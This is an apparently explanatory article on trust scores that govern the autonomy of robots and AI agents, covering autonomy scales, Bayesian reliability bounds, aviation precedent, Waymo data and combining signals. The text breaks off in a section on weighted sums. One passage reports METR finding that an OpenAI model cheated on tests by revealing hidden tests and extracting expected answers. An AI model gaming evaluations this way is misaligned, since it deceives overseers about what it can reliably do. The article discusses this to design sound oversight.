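# Trust scores that set the autonomy of robots and AI agents, and how they should treat unfamiliar inputs

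## What a trust score is and what it controls

A trust score is a number that engineers compute from evidence about a robot or an AI agent and use to decide how much the system may do without a person. (An AI agent is software built around one or more AI models that takes actions, such as running code or changing a database, as well as producing text.) The score changes while the system works. The system may act alone while the score is high, but if the score falls, it must wait for a person's approval, stop, or hand over to a fallback, such as a simpler controller or a human operator.

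Trust scores are appealing because they could reduce the time people spend on supervision. A machine that has done a job well several hundred times plausibly needs less supervision than a new one. But past tasks are good evidence only about similar tasks, so a high score may mean little when the system meets an unfamiliar input, one unlike those engineers used to train or score it.

Take an invented example, a hospital robot that carries medicines and samples between wards. It has four autonomy levels, which are simply sets of permissions in ascending order:

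- Level 0: the robot stands still, or a person drives it remotely.
- Level 1: a person approves each trip.
- Level 2: the robot travels by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- Level 3: the robot works alone.

This hypothetical robot's record is the hospital's log of its 400 deliveries, of which 392 (98%) needed no intervention. The hospital has to decide what level of autonomy that record justifies, and what should happen if a burst pipe floods the usual corridor.

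### Attitude, reliability and number

People use "trust" to mean an attitude toward a system, the system's actual reliability, or a computed score. *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from the US research corporation MITRE, distinguishes the first two. It uses "trust" for how people regard a system, which depends on what they have seen and who they are. For example, a teenager who grew up with tablets will trust a self-parking car more readily than a man in his sixties who changes his own oil will. "Trustworthiness" is the system's actual competency, given its authority and the harm its mistakes could do, whether or not anyone can measure it.

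A nurse who saw the invented robot block a doorway last week may distrust it, but her distrust doesn't change its true success rate. That rate is unknown, and the 98% is an estimate of it from 400 trips. A trust score is calculated from estimates of this kind. MITRE's rule is that authority should match demonstrated competency, given the circumstances and the possible consequences. A trust score is one way to apply this rule, and it works only to the extent that it tracks competency.

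A reliability figure also needs to specify the conditions it applies to. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) ties reliability to consistent behaviour within the system's intended operating conditions, with a failure rate that is acceptable for the deployment. It cites ISO 21448, a safety standard under which engineers should define those conditions, detect when the system has left them and then trigger a safe fallback. For the invented robot, "98% reliable" applies only to particular corridors and loads.

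The name of a published trust score does not reliably show which kind of trust it measures. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes a trust metric for which judges rate qualities such as understandability and personal attachment from 1 to 5, but it notes that these ratings do not directly measure human psychological trust. *KYA* (2026) proposes a "trust layer" in which a higher number means more danger. One bank agent scores 77, which counts as high, including 30 points because it runs without governance controls, 20 because it handles financial data, and 12 for a tool that needs administrator rights. The score is based on permissions and data, so an agent could reach 77 before finishing its first task. Such a score helps in deciding how good a track record to require of an agent, but the track record itself is still needed.

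### Autonomy levels

A higher trust score lets a robot or AI agent act with less checking. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) pairs an assessment of trustworthiness, based on accumulated experience, with how often one party checks on the other, and treats trust as a way to reduce checking. Autonomy levels make that reduction in steps.

The best-known scale of autonomy, and one of the oldest, is the set of ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Roehr and Shi, in *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, explain that these levels mainly concern who takes the initiative. At level six, for example, the machine acts automatically unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. Parasuraman and colleagues later gave separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, choosing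 an action and carrying it out, so a robot can have a high level of automation for mapping a corridor but a low one for deciding to enter a lift. Roehr and Shi use three modes for their own robots: manual, mixed-initiative (the robot works and requests help, while operators monitor several machines and may step in) and fully autonomous.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It keeps the model, the tools and the request the same at every level and changes only that role. The request comes from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI.

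| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both edit the plan and share the tasks; the user can take over any of them |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks the user for preferences and expertise |
| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only about obstacles, such as a login, or consequential actions |
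| L5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can read logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Level numbers on different scales can't be compared directly. Human approval appears at level 1 on the invented robot's scale, because a person approves every trip, and at L4 on this scale, because the agent asks only occasionally.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before each action, and a weak one may run unsupervised on simple, well-defined work. A trust score depends on this separation because it raises or lowers the level of autonomy while the machine stays the same. The level changes much less in Feng and colleagues' own scheme, in which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer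 would have to renew the certificate after changing any of them. The two ideas are compatible, since the certificate could set a ceiling and the score could set the level beneath it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted Feng and colleagues' five levels to sort companies' in-house agents by risk.

### The control loop

A trust score works in a loop. The system performs a task, and the software logs the outcome, recomputes the score and compares it with a set of thresholds. If the score has crossed a threshold, the autonomy level changes, sometimes only after a waiting period or with a person's consent. The system continues at its new level, and the next outcomes go back into the score. For an AI agent, this loop surrounds the one Al-Refai and colleagues describe, in which the agent observes, reasons, acts and updates its memory.

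In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), three engineers at Ericsson, score the software tools that AI agents use to manage a mobile network. They give an example in which a tool's behavior lowers its score and the score limits its permissions. The tool recommends antenna settings and starts with 100 points. A faulty update makes its recommendations drift from the approved settings. The drift rates 60 on a scale of 0 to 100 and has a weight of 0.3, so the tool loses 18 points, leaving it at 82. Network performance then drops after the tool's changes, which takes off 10 points, and a logged anomaly takes off 3 more. At 69, the tool is below the threshold of 70 and becomes "monitored", which means it keeps its permissions but the operator watches it more closely. After 24 hours without recovery, further drift lowers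 the score to 45. The tool becomes "restricted" and can still read network data but no longer change anything.

Regaining trust is harder than losing it. A monitored tool regains full trust after a clean period if its score is high enough, while a restricted tool also needs an operator's approval. That approval matters because penalties fade during periods without anomalies, and a tool that is not allowed to write cannot make writing errors. Its score therefore recovers partly because it has no opportunity to make them.

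The scheme also lowers a tool by only one state at a time. If a fully trusted tool's score drops from 80 to 20 at once, the tool still moves only to the monitored state, where by default it keeps its write access for at least 24 hours. Sharma and colleagues want to prevent a brief disturbance, such as a performance dip during maintenance, from triggering a shutdown. But the slow descent creates excess authority, which is time a system spends at a higher level than its current score supports. This is tolerable during a maintenance dip but hard to justify if an attacker has taken over the tool. Sharma and colleagues evaluated the framework in simulation and offer the thresholds and weights as illustrations.

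### Slow and fast signals

Suppose that delivery 401 ends with a nurse dragging the hypothetical robot out of a lift door. Its success rate falls from 98% to 97.8%. The drop should be small, since one bad trip in 401 is weak evidence of decline, but a signal this slow cannot stop a trip that is going wrong now. Fast signals concern the present input. One is the system's confidence, its own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. Another comes from a novelty detector, a component that estimates how much the input differs from past data.

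Roehr and Shi built a switching rule out of one signal of each kind, for a project that planned a rover and a smaller scout robot for the Moon. The slow signal, τ, is the operator's trust, which they equate with the robot's reliability on a task:

τ = w · P(success at this level, under these conditions) + (1 − w) · P(success, prior)

The weight w is the number of logged runs divided by a required minimum, capped at 1. With a prior of 0.5 and a minimum of 100 runs, a robot that has succeeded in 45 of its first 50 runs gets a trust score of τ = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The robot may move to a higher level after 100 runs with at least 80% success. Because a new level brings new unknowns, the trust earned at the old level then serves only as the prior for the new one.

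The fast signal, κ, is the robot's self-confidence, an estimate of its chance of completing the current task. It draws on experience, on diagnostics such as battery status, and on the state of the task; in navigation it should fall when the robot cannot find a path or cannot follow the one it has. τ stays fixed during a task and κ varies. The robot may act autonomously only while

κ > 1 − τ

In the simulation, κ stayed above 0.9 during normal operation, and random events lowered it. When it fell below the threshold, the robot requested help from a simulated operator. The help took about a minute and failed one time in ten. After one such failure, the robot dropped to manual control.

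Under this rule, the better a robot's record, the less effect the fast signal has. A robot with τ = 0.5 brings in an operator when its self-confidence falls below 0.5, but the invented hospital robot, with τ = 0.98, would carry on until its self-confidence fell to 0.02. This is the opposite of what is needed when the present input is unlike anything in the record. Roehr and Shi tested no real robot and left the calculation of κ largely to later work. They also acknowledge that a plain success rate treats many small errors and a few critical ones alike.

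### Engines, airports and AI agents

Aviation regulators have for decades granted more authority as a record builds. A twin-engine airliner that loses one engine has to reach an airport on the other, so regulators limit how far its route may be from a suitable airport, measured in minutes of flying time on one engine. In 1953 the US limit became 60 minutes. As engines improved, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, according to its 2008 guidance for airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)*. MITRE cites this practice as a model for autonomous systems, which would begin under tight constraints that are relaxed as confidence grows.

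The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to its airworthiness rules, normally requires a manufacturer that relies on service experience to show 250,000 engine-hours across the world fleet. The rate of in-flight shutdowns, averaged over 12 months, must also be at most 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for approval up to 120 minutes, 0.02 (one shutdown in 50,000 engine-hours) for up to 180 minutes, and 0.01 beyond that.

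Airlines monitor their own fleets against separate limits, and a rate above the limit triggers an investigation. The airline does not automatically lose its approval, though the FAA may shorten the permitted distance if the airline's maintenance or operations are at fault. The FAA cautions that in a small fleet, a single shutdown can push the rate far above the standard. Airlines also rely on checks that are faster than the 12-month average. They should analyse engine data at least every five days, and mechanics normally inspect the aircraft in the last hours before an extended flight.

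The precedent is imperfect. The FAA later let airlines qualify without service experience on the particular combination of airframe and engine if they could show competence in other ways, and it has granted most later approvals on that basis. Engines are also an easier case than robots, because shutdowns are simple to count and an engine does much the same work cruising over the Pacific as over Kansas, whereas a hospital corridor where a robot works can change overnight.

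Several papers extend earned authority to AI agents, but they attach the score or level to different things. *AgentCap* (2026) scores each agent and withdraws permissions as anomalies accumulate. *Soei* (2026) proposes levels that a coding agent earns for one class of task. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) attaches a level to each skill, so a sales agent may assess new customers alone while its contract negotiations stay under tighter control. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten component scores into one number from 0 to 100, which goes into an evaluation report for people to act on. The scores also rest on very different amounts of evidence. An agent under *AgentCap* starts at 0.8 by default, before it has done anything, whereas the invented robot needed 400 deliveries to reach 0.98.

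## Measuring reliability from the system's record

A success rate depends on what counts as a success and on who decides. The hypothetical hospital robot scores 98% because the hospital counts every delivery without an intervention as a success, whatever else happened on the way.

### What counts as a success

A log can show whether the medicine reached the right ward on time, whether a person corrected the robot's route before it set off, whether someone overrode the robot during the trip, and whether it nearly hit anyone. The same trip can count as a success on one of these measures and a failure on another. Suppose that on 12 of the 392 successful deliveries the robot stopped only just short of a patient. If the hospital counts those near misses as failures, the success rate falls to 95%. If it instead ignores near misses, reviews the 8 interventions and finds that 4 were needless because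 the robot would have coped, the rate rises to 99%. The failure rate for the same trips is therefore 5% or 1%, depending on what the hospital counts as a failure.

Labels from different sources are also hard to compare. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has to report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, while the data on human drivers come mostly from police reports. The US road-safety regulator estimates that police never hear about 32% of crashes with injuries. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than one mile per hour. Raw counts would therefore make the taxis look worse by comparison, because many of human drivers' minor collisions go unrecorded. Waymo instead focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, and raises the human rate for injury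 crashes to allow for the missing reports.

An automatic test often labels an AI agent's results, and an agent can pass the test without doing the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June while estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

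| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of both. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

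Whether to count an exploit as a success depends on the purpose. Someone measuring raw capability could argue for counting some exploits, since finding them takes skill. A trust score shouldn't reward them, because a person who delegates a task wants the agent to do it within the rules. Even METR's standard rule is lenient for a trust score, because it gives a cheat and an honest failure the same mark. An agent that reports it cannot finish is safer to leave unsupervised than one that fakes a result, so it makes sense to log cheating separately. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the count partly reflects the test.

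### The Beta estimate and its lower bound

Once every task has a label, the simplest model treats the tasks as independent tosses of one biased coin. Let p be the true success rate. The probability of a particular sequence of s successes and f failures is then

pˢ · (1 − p)ᶠ

Before looking at the record, engineers need a starting belief about p, which statisticians call a prior. The convenient choice is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. With a = b = 1 the density is flat, so every success rate is equally plausible. This is the uniform prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the record, and the exponents simply add:

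pᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ᶠ⁻¹

This is the density of Beta(a + s, b + f), up to a constant. Updating the estimate therefore only requires adding 1 to a after each success or to b after each failure. The mean of the new distribution is (a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

The mean does not show how much evidence it is based on. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.90, but the second reflects about ten times as much evidence. Their lower bounds, the values that p exceeds with 95% probability, differ. For Beta(9, 1), the probability that p is below L is L⁹, and setting L⁹ = 0.05 gives L ≈ 0.72. For Beta(90, 10), the lower bound is about 0.85, calculated numerically. Starting from a uniform prior, Beta(9, 1) results from eight successes and no failures, and Beta(90, 10) results from 89 successes and nine failures. A score that uses the lower bound therefore ranks a system with nine failures above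 one with a perfect record, which is right because eight tasks provide very little evidence.

With a uniform prior, the hospital robot's 392 successes and 8 failures give a Beta(393, 9) posterior with a mean of 0.978 and a lower bound of about 0.964, so as many as one delivery in 28 could need an intervention. If the hospital counts the 12 near misses as failures, the lower bound drops to 0.928. If it removes the 4 needless interventions instead, the bound rises to 0.977. These two bounds differ by more than three times the gap between the robot's original mean and lower bound, so for this robot, agreeing on the labels matters more than collecting another few hundred trips.

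The prior matters most when the record is short. Suppose a new agent starts with a default score of 0.8, which could be the mean of Beta(4, 1) or of Beta(80, 20). After ten straight failures, the first falls to 0.27 and the second only to 0.73. How fast the agent can lose trust depends on the prior's weight (the sum of its two parameters), so developers who publish only the starting score leave out information needed to interpret it.

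The coin model also assumes that outcomes are independent. If all 8 interventions happened on one afternoon because of one dirty sensor, the hospital had one problem, not eight. Likewise, 392 successes on the same corridor at the same quiet hour are much weaker evidence about the hospital than 392 successes spread across its wards and shifts. In both cases the formula counts repeated observations as new evidence, so the lower bound can be too high.

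### Failures that have not happened yet

The hospital cares more about injuries than about interventions, and the robot has not injured anyone in 400 deliveries. If the true injury rate per delivery is q, the probability of n deliveries without an injury is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that still leaves a clean record at least a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The Beta estimate with a uniform prior gives almost the same answer.

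For the robot, 3/400 is 0.75%, or one injury every 133 deliveries. No hospital would accept that rate, but 400 deliveries without an injury are too few to rule it out. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 deliveries without an injury, or 41 years at 20 deliveries a day.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

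A real fleet will probably have a fatal crash at some point, and the number of miles required then grows. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate of about the human level to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and safer cars would have fewer failures to count. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating that they are safer than human drivers, the cars would need 11 billion miles if they were truly 20% safer and 215 billion if they were only 5% safer.

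*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such calculations use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not apply to the 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the exact formula for a run without failures. They used the normal approximation for the larger figures, which all involve at least 96 deaths.

A more serious objection is that Kalra and Paddock considered only the mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a co-author of a later reanalysis points out that nobody would develop a car without many precautions, and that these justify some confidence before it drives its first mile. In the terms used above, Kalra and Paddock left out an informative prior. The objection is fair, but a prior strong enough to support a claim of one death per 100 million miles needs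 very good evidence that the precautions work.

Driverless mileage has grown greatly since 2016. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Waymo says this is still too few to test for a difference in fatal crashes alone, so it does not report them separately. The same mileage is ample for comparing more common events. Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out to about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. These are Waymo's own figures, but it takes the crashes from reports it must file with the regulator and publishes the data for others to check.

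A trust score for a hospital robot has the same limitation. A few hundred tasks can support a claim about interventions, but claims about rare disasters need other evidence, such as physical limits on speed and force, simulation, and deliberate tests of dangerous situations.

### Choosing which evidence to count

So far, every past delivery has counted equally, although the robot and the hospital both change. Engineers can let old evidence fade by multiplying the logged successes and failures by a factor slightly below 1 before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 0.99, an outcome from 100 deliveries ago counts 37% as much as a new one, and the effective size of the record never exceeds 100. This makes the estimate less certain. At the same 98% success rate, the robot's lower bound falls from 0.964 to about 0.94. Even if the robot never failed again, the bound could not rise above 0.97,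 because the rule of three applies to an effective 100 trips however long the robot has worked. Showing very high reliability therefore requires a factor closer to 1, which makes the bound slower to reflect a fault such as a worn wheel.

#### One record or several

Suppose that 40 of the 400 deliveries involved a lift and that 6 of the 8 interventions happened on those trips. The robot succeeded on 99.4% of the other 360 trips, with a lower bound of 98.3%, but on only 85% of the trips with a lift, with a lower bound of 73%. The overall success rate of 98% isn't accurate for either kind of trip. It would also fall if the hospital moved its pharmacy to another floor and more trips needed a lift, even if the robot didn't change.

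Separate records solve this problem but leave less evidence in each record. If the hospital splits the lift trips further by lift and time of day, it will soon have records of two or three trips each. A compromise is to start each skill from a weak prior based on related skills and give its own record more weight as it grows. Unfamiliar inputs raise the same question of how much weight to give evidence from a similar but different situation.

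*The Agentic Company OS* sets autonomy separately for each skill. At its second-highest level, an agent acts by itself and a person checks only a sample of its work. If the person checks 10% of 400 tasks and finds no failures, the record contains 40 successes and 360 unlabeled tasks. The rule of three then puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 7.5%. Counting the unchecked tasks as successes would lower that limit to 0.75% without any evidence that the agent is more reliable.

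#### Severity

The hospital could weight failures by severity, counting an injury as, say, 50 failures, so that a crushed foot doesn't count the same as a scuffed wall. This may be useful for ranking systems, but the Beta formula counts independent trials, and one injury is not 50 independent trials. The true success rate would therefore no longer exceed the "lower bound" with 95% probability.

Keeping a separate record for each level of severity avoids the problem. Waymo does this with cumulative categories, such as "serious injury or worse". The company explains that if a category covered only serious injuries, a technology that turned serious injuries into deaths would appear to make the roads safer. The hospital could keep one record for interventions (8 in 400) and another for injuries or worse (0 in 400), with a separate requirement for each.

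#### After a model update

A reliability record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. If the hospital installs a new navigation model overnight, the 400 deliveries are evidence of how reliable the old model was. *The Agentic Company OS* cites research showing that a new version of a model can behave worse than its predecessor, so engineers cannot assume that an update is an improvement.

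When a system's software changes, its operators could erase its reliability record. This is safe, but they would have to rebuild the record after each update, which is especially hard when the software changes every week. They could also keep the whole record. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because smaller groups would give weaker statistics, and because recent miles make up most of the total anyway. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect its cars have had so far. To decide whether a new release is safe, Waymo separately evaluates each candidate against acceptance criteria.

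Between those extremes, engineers can carry over part of the record as a prior. If the hospital keeps 10% of the old counts, the updated robot starts with a lower bound of about 0.90 instead of 0.964, and the bound rises again as the robot completes more tasks successfully. Engineers choose the percentage by judging how much the update changed. They might keep 90% after adding a new map for one ward, but almost nothing after installing a new vision model. Rerunning logged tasks through the new model can help them decide, although old recordings show only the situations that the old model's choices led to.

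The mailing-list contributor in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepts that it is normally wrong to assume the system has not changed, but uses that assumption as a best case. If a safety claim fails even when every past mile counts in full, there is no need to argue about how much to discount those miles after an update.

### Learning competence from human feedback

A record for each skill is still coarse, because crossing a road is a different job in light traffic than in heavy traffic. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that learns from human feedback how independently it can take each action in each situation. The planner's four autonomy levels match the hospital robot's.

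The planner combines three models. The first describes the environment, including the possible actions, their likely results and their costs. The second lists the autonomy levels and specifies which the system may use for each action in each situation. The third predicts how the person will respond. At level 1 the person approves or disapproves, and at level 2 the person either overrides the system or lets it continue. The probabilities of these responses are unknown at first, so the system estimates them from feedback.

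With those estimates, the planner can predict the result of an action at every level:

- At level 0, the person acts, and the outcome depends on what they do.
- At level 1, the action goes ahead if the person approves it. Otherwise nothing changes.
- At level 2, the action goes ahead unless the person overrides it, in which case the person determines what happens next.
- At level 3, the action goes ahead.

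The planner then chooses the actions and autonomy levels that reach the goal at the lowest expected cost, including human help. Suppose a nurse needs one minute to approve the hypothetical robot's entry into a lift, or half a minute to watch it enter, plus ten minutes if she has to override it. Supervision takes less of the nurse's time on average only if the chance of an override is below 5%, so the robot's estimate of that chance determines which level it chooses.

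The system cannot learn how people respond at an autonomy level it has never used, so it sometimes tries a neighbouring level, preferring those it predicts will be less burdensome. A person must first approve any level that is not yet on the permitted list.

Basich and colleagues define a system's competence for an action in a given situation as the level of autonomy that would be optimal if the system knew exactly how the person would respond. They prove that the system eventually chooses this level in every situation, whatever its first guesses about the person. As feedback accumulates, its estimates of how likely each response is approach the true probabilities, until more feedback no longer changes which level is optimal. Exploration also always has some chance of reaching that level.

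The proof assumes that the system keeps encountering every combination of situation and action, and that a chain of levels the person is willing to allow leads from its starting level to the best one. It also assumes that the probabilities of the person's responses depend only on the situation and don't drift over time. Basich and colleagues argue that feedback will stop drifting once the person knows the system, as long as the system's abilities stay fixed. A model update breaks that condition, and they leave the question of how to relearn faster after such changes to future work.

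The theorem also guarantees less than the word "competence" suggests, because it concerns the robot and the person together. Basich and colleagues state that the system is only as competent as the person believes it to be. A robot whose supervisor wrongly thinks it can't handle doors will learn to ask for help at doors, and it will learn that it needs no supervision if the supervisor never overrides it because he isn't paying attention.

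#### The experiments

Basich and colleagues tested the planner in simulation, averaging the results over ten trials. In the first two experiments, a robot delivered packages on a campus with crosswalks and doors. Some crosswalks had poor visibility, which the robot's model did not include, and door colours meant different things in each building, so the robot had to learn from feedback where it could proceed alone. At first, it could only ask for approval or hand over to a person at these obstacles.

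When the robot repeated one delivery, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150 it had stopped asking, and it did 87.5% of its actions alone and left 12.5% to a person. By then, after about 275 pieces of feedback, it chose the best level of autonomy in nearly all of the situations it could still encounter on its route, but in only about 90% of all situations on the map. When the start and destination varied, it chose the best level in about 95% of all situations on the map by episode 150 and nearly 100% by episode 450, after about 375 pieces of feedback. Varying the deliveries slowed learning on any one route but produced a record that was useful for new ones.

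The third experiment simulated a car that had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. Basich and colleagues let the car apply what it had learned on one single-lane road to another, but it could not generalise from approval to edge out when an oncoming vehicle was far away to cases where one was closer. The car reached almost 90% with fewer than 60 pieces of feedback and eventually passed the obstacle without any supervision.

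These percentages measure how often the system chose the best level given the simulated person's responses. They are not accident rates, and Basich and colleagues left tests with real people for future work. In the driving experiment, the car's record stopped growing once it drove entirely at level 3, because that level involves no person and so produces no feedback. If the car's brakes then deteriorated, its competence estimate would not change. A system at the highest level needs another source of feedback, such as audits of a random sample of trips.

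Keeping a separate record for each situation also works only if the system can tell the situations apart. Basich and colleagues give the example of a robot that can push doors open but not pull them. If it can't distinguish the two kinds of door, the supervisor's answers will seem random, even though the supervisor correctly approves only the push doors. The robot then settles on a cautious level of autonomy for all doors, which is safe but wastes the supervisor's time.

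### What reviewers miss and what they prevent

Real supervisors are less consistent than the one in the theorem. In *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) criticise the earlier model, which two of them helped create, for assuming a single operator who never varies or makes mistakes. Their extended model includes the operator's state, such as whether they are tired or busy. In one example, expert operators can steer a robot across ice but apprentices cannot, and each kind is on duty half the time. The original model averages the two and estimates that human help on ice works about half the time, so the robot always takes the safe route to a less valuable destination. With the extended model, the robot takes the better route whenever an expert is available.

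That solution assumes that the system can observe the operator's state. It may have a record of who is on duty, but it usually can't detect whether that person is paying attention. In the log, a good system with a careful reviewer looks just like a poor system with a reviewer who approves everything, because both produce few corrections. Success can also make the problem worse. A reviewer who has approved 300 good routes in a row has little reason to study the next one, and as the reviewer becomes complacent and makes fewer corrections, the trust score rises further.

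Seeded checks can show how often a reviewer misses faults. The hospital mixes routes with known faults, such as one through a ward closed for infection control, among the routes awaiting approval, and sets the software to block them whatever the reviewer decides. Suppose the reviewer normally corrects 2% of routes and catches 12 of 20 seeded faults, or 60%. If she catches real faults at the same rate, about 2% / 0.6, or 3.3%, of routes are faulty. Because twenty checks are a small sample, the Beta formula gives a lower bound of only 42% for her catch rate. The true share of faulty routes could therefore be nearly 5%, more than twice the correction rate.

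This calculation works only if the seeded faults resemble real ones. If they are easier to spot, the hospital will overestimate the reviewer's attention, and if she learns to recognise them, it will measure only her skill at recognising tests. Frequent seeding may also make her more alert than usual, so a hospital that wants to know her normal catch rate should seed faults rarely and collect results over a longer period.

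A careful reviewer biases the record in a different way, by preventing the failures that the hospital needs to know about. Suppose that 4 of the 8 interventions on the robot's record stopped it from hitting someone. Without supervision, it would have injured people on 1% of its trips, but the log shows no injuries, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75%. That bound is correct only for the robot and its reviewer together, so it cannot justify removing the reviewer.

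Robots get some help that their logs don't record. If a porter moves a trolley before the robot arrives, the delivery counts as an unaided success. Similarly, Waymo's driverless taxis can request information from remote staff in unusual situations, so the company's crash rates describe the cars with that support available.

One remedy is to work out what would have happened without the intervention. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers of driverless cars analyse whether a car would have crashed if the test driver had not taken control. The hospital could replay its 8 interventions in a simulator and label each one needless, harmless or dangerous. These labels depend on assumptions about how a patient would have moved, so borderline cases should count as failures.

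Another option is a trial in which the system proposes actions while a person does the work, as at the lowest level in *The Agentic Company OS*. The system can't hurt anyone, and its proposals are logged before anyone corrects them. But comparing those proposals with the person's actions shows only whether the system would have chosen the same next step, not how it would have dealt with the consequences of its own mistakes, because it never carries out its proposals.

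## Combining several signals into one score

Engineers can combine reliability, as measured from the record, with other signals in one trust score. The system's confidence is one of these, and four more are common:

- Health is the state of the hardware and software, such as the battery, the sensors and the processor load.
- Drift is the distance between the system's present behaviour and a reference, such as its behaviour at the last calibration.
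- Familiarity is the similarity between the present input and past data, as estimated by a novelty detector.
- Stakes are the harm that a mistake on this task could do.

Braun, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *Model Predictive Degree of Automation Regulation for Mobile Robots*, use a robot's health to adjust its autonomy during a task. One of their two controllers switches between levels of autonomy. The other blends a remote operator's commands with the robot's, in a ratio from 0 (manual control) to 1 (full autonomy). Their evidence comes from feasibility studies in simulation.

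Stakes differ from the other signals because they describe the task, not the system or its input. Suppose the hospital gave reliability a weight of 0.8 and low stakes a weight of 0.2. A robot that succeeds on 98% of its trips and carries blood for an emergency operation (rated 0.1 for low stakes) would score 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.804. A robot that succeeds on 78% of its trips and carries clean linen (rated 0.9) would also score 0.804. Nobody could use the score to tell the two robots apart, or check it against the log, because it doesn't correspond to any success rate.

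Letting the stakes set the threshold is better, because the score keeps the same meaning everywhere and only the required score changes. Sharma and colleagues at Ericsson do this for the tools that manage a mobile network. Normally, a tool is monitored more closely below 70 points and loses write access below 50. They suggest raising these thresholds to 85 and 70 for safety-critical services and lowering them to 60 and 40 for best-effort services.

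### One trip under four rules

Suppose the hypothetical hospital robot reaches the flooded corridor. Its reliability is 0.98, its health is 0.95, and the novelty detector rates the scene's familiarity at 0.05. The hospital has given these signals weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the robot must stop and call a person if its score is below 0.75.

| Rule | Formula | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
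| Weighted sum | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ | 0.785 | Continues |
| Weighted sum with a cap | The weighted sum, but at most 0.30 if a critical signal is at or below 0.30 | 0.30 | Stops |
| Minimum | min(s₁, s₂, s₃) | 0.05 | Stops |
| Unmerged vector | (s₁, s₂, s₃), with a cutoff for each signal | (0.98, 0.95, 0.05) | Stops if the familiarity cutoff is above 0.05 |

The weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49 + 0.285 + 0.01 = 0.785. The robot drives into the water because its high scores for past performance in dry corridors and battery charge outweigh the low third score.

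### The weighted sum

A signal can lower a weighted sum by no more than its weight. Familiarity has a weight of 0.2, so even a reading of zero would leave the robot at 0.775. A signal needs a weight above 0.25 to bring an otherwise perfect score below a cutoff of 0.75, and no more than three signals can have weights that high. The sum also isn't a probability, so a score of 0.785 does not mean that the robot would get through the flood on 78.5% of attempts.

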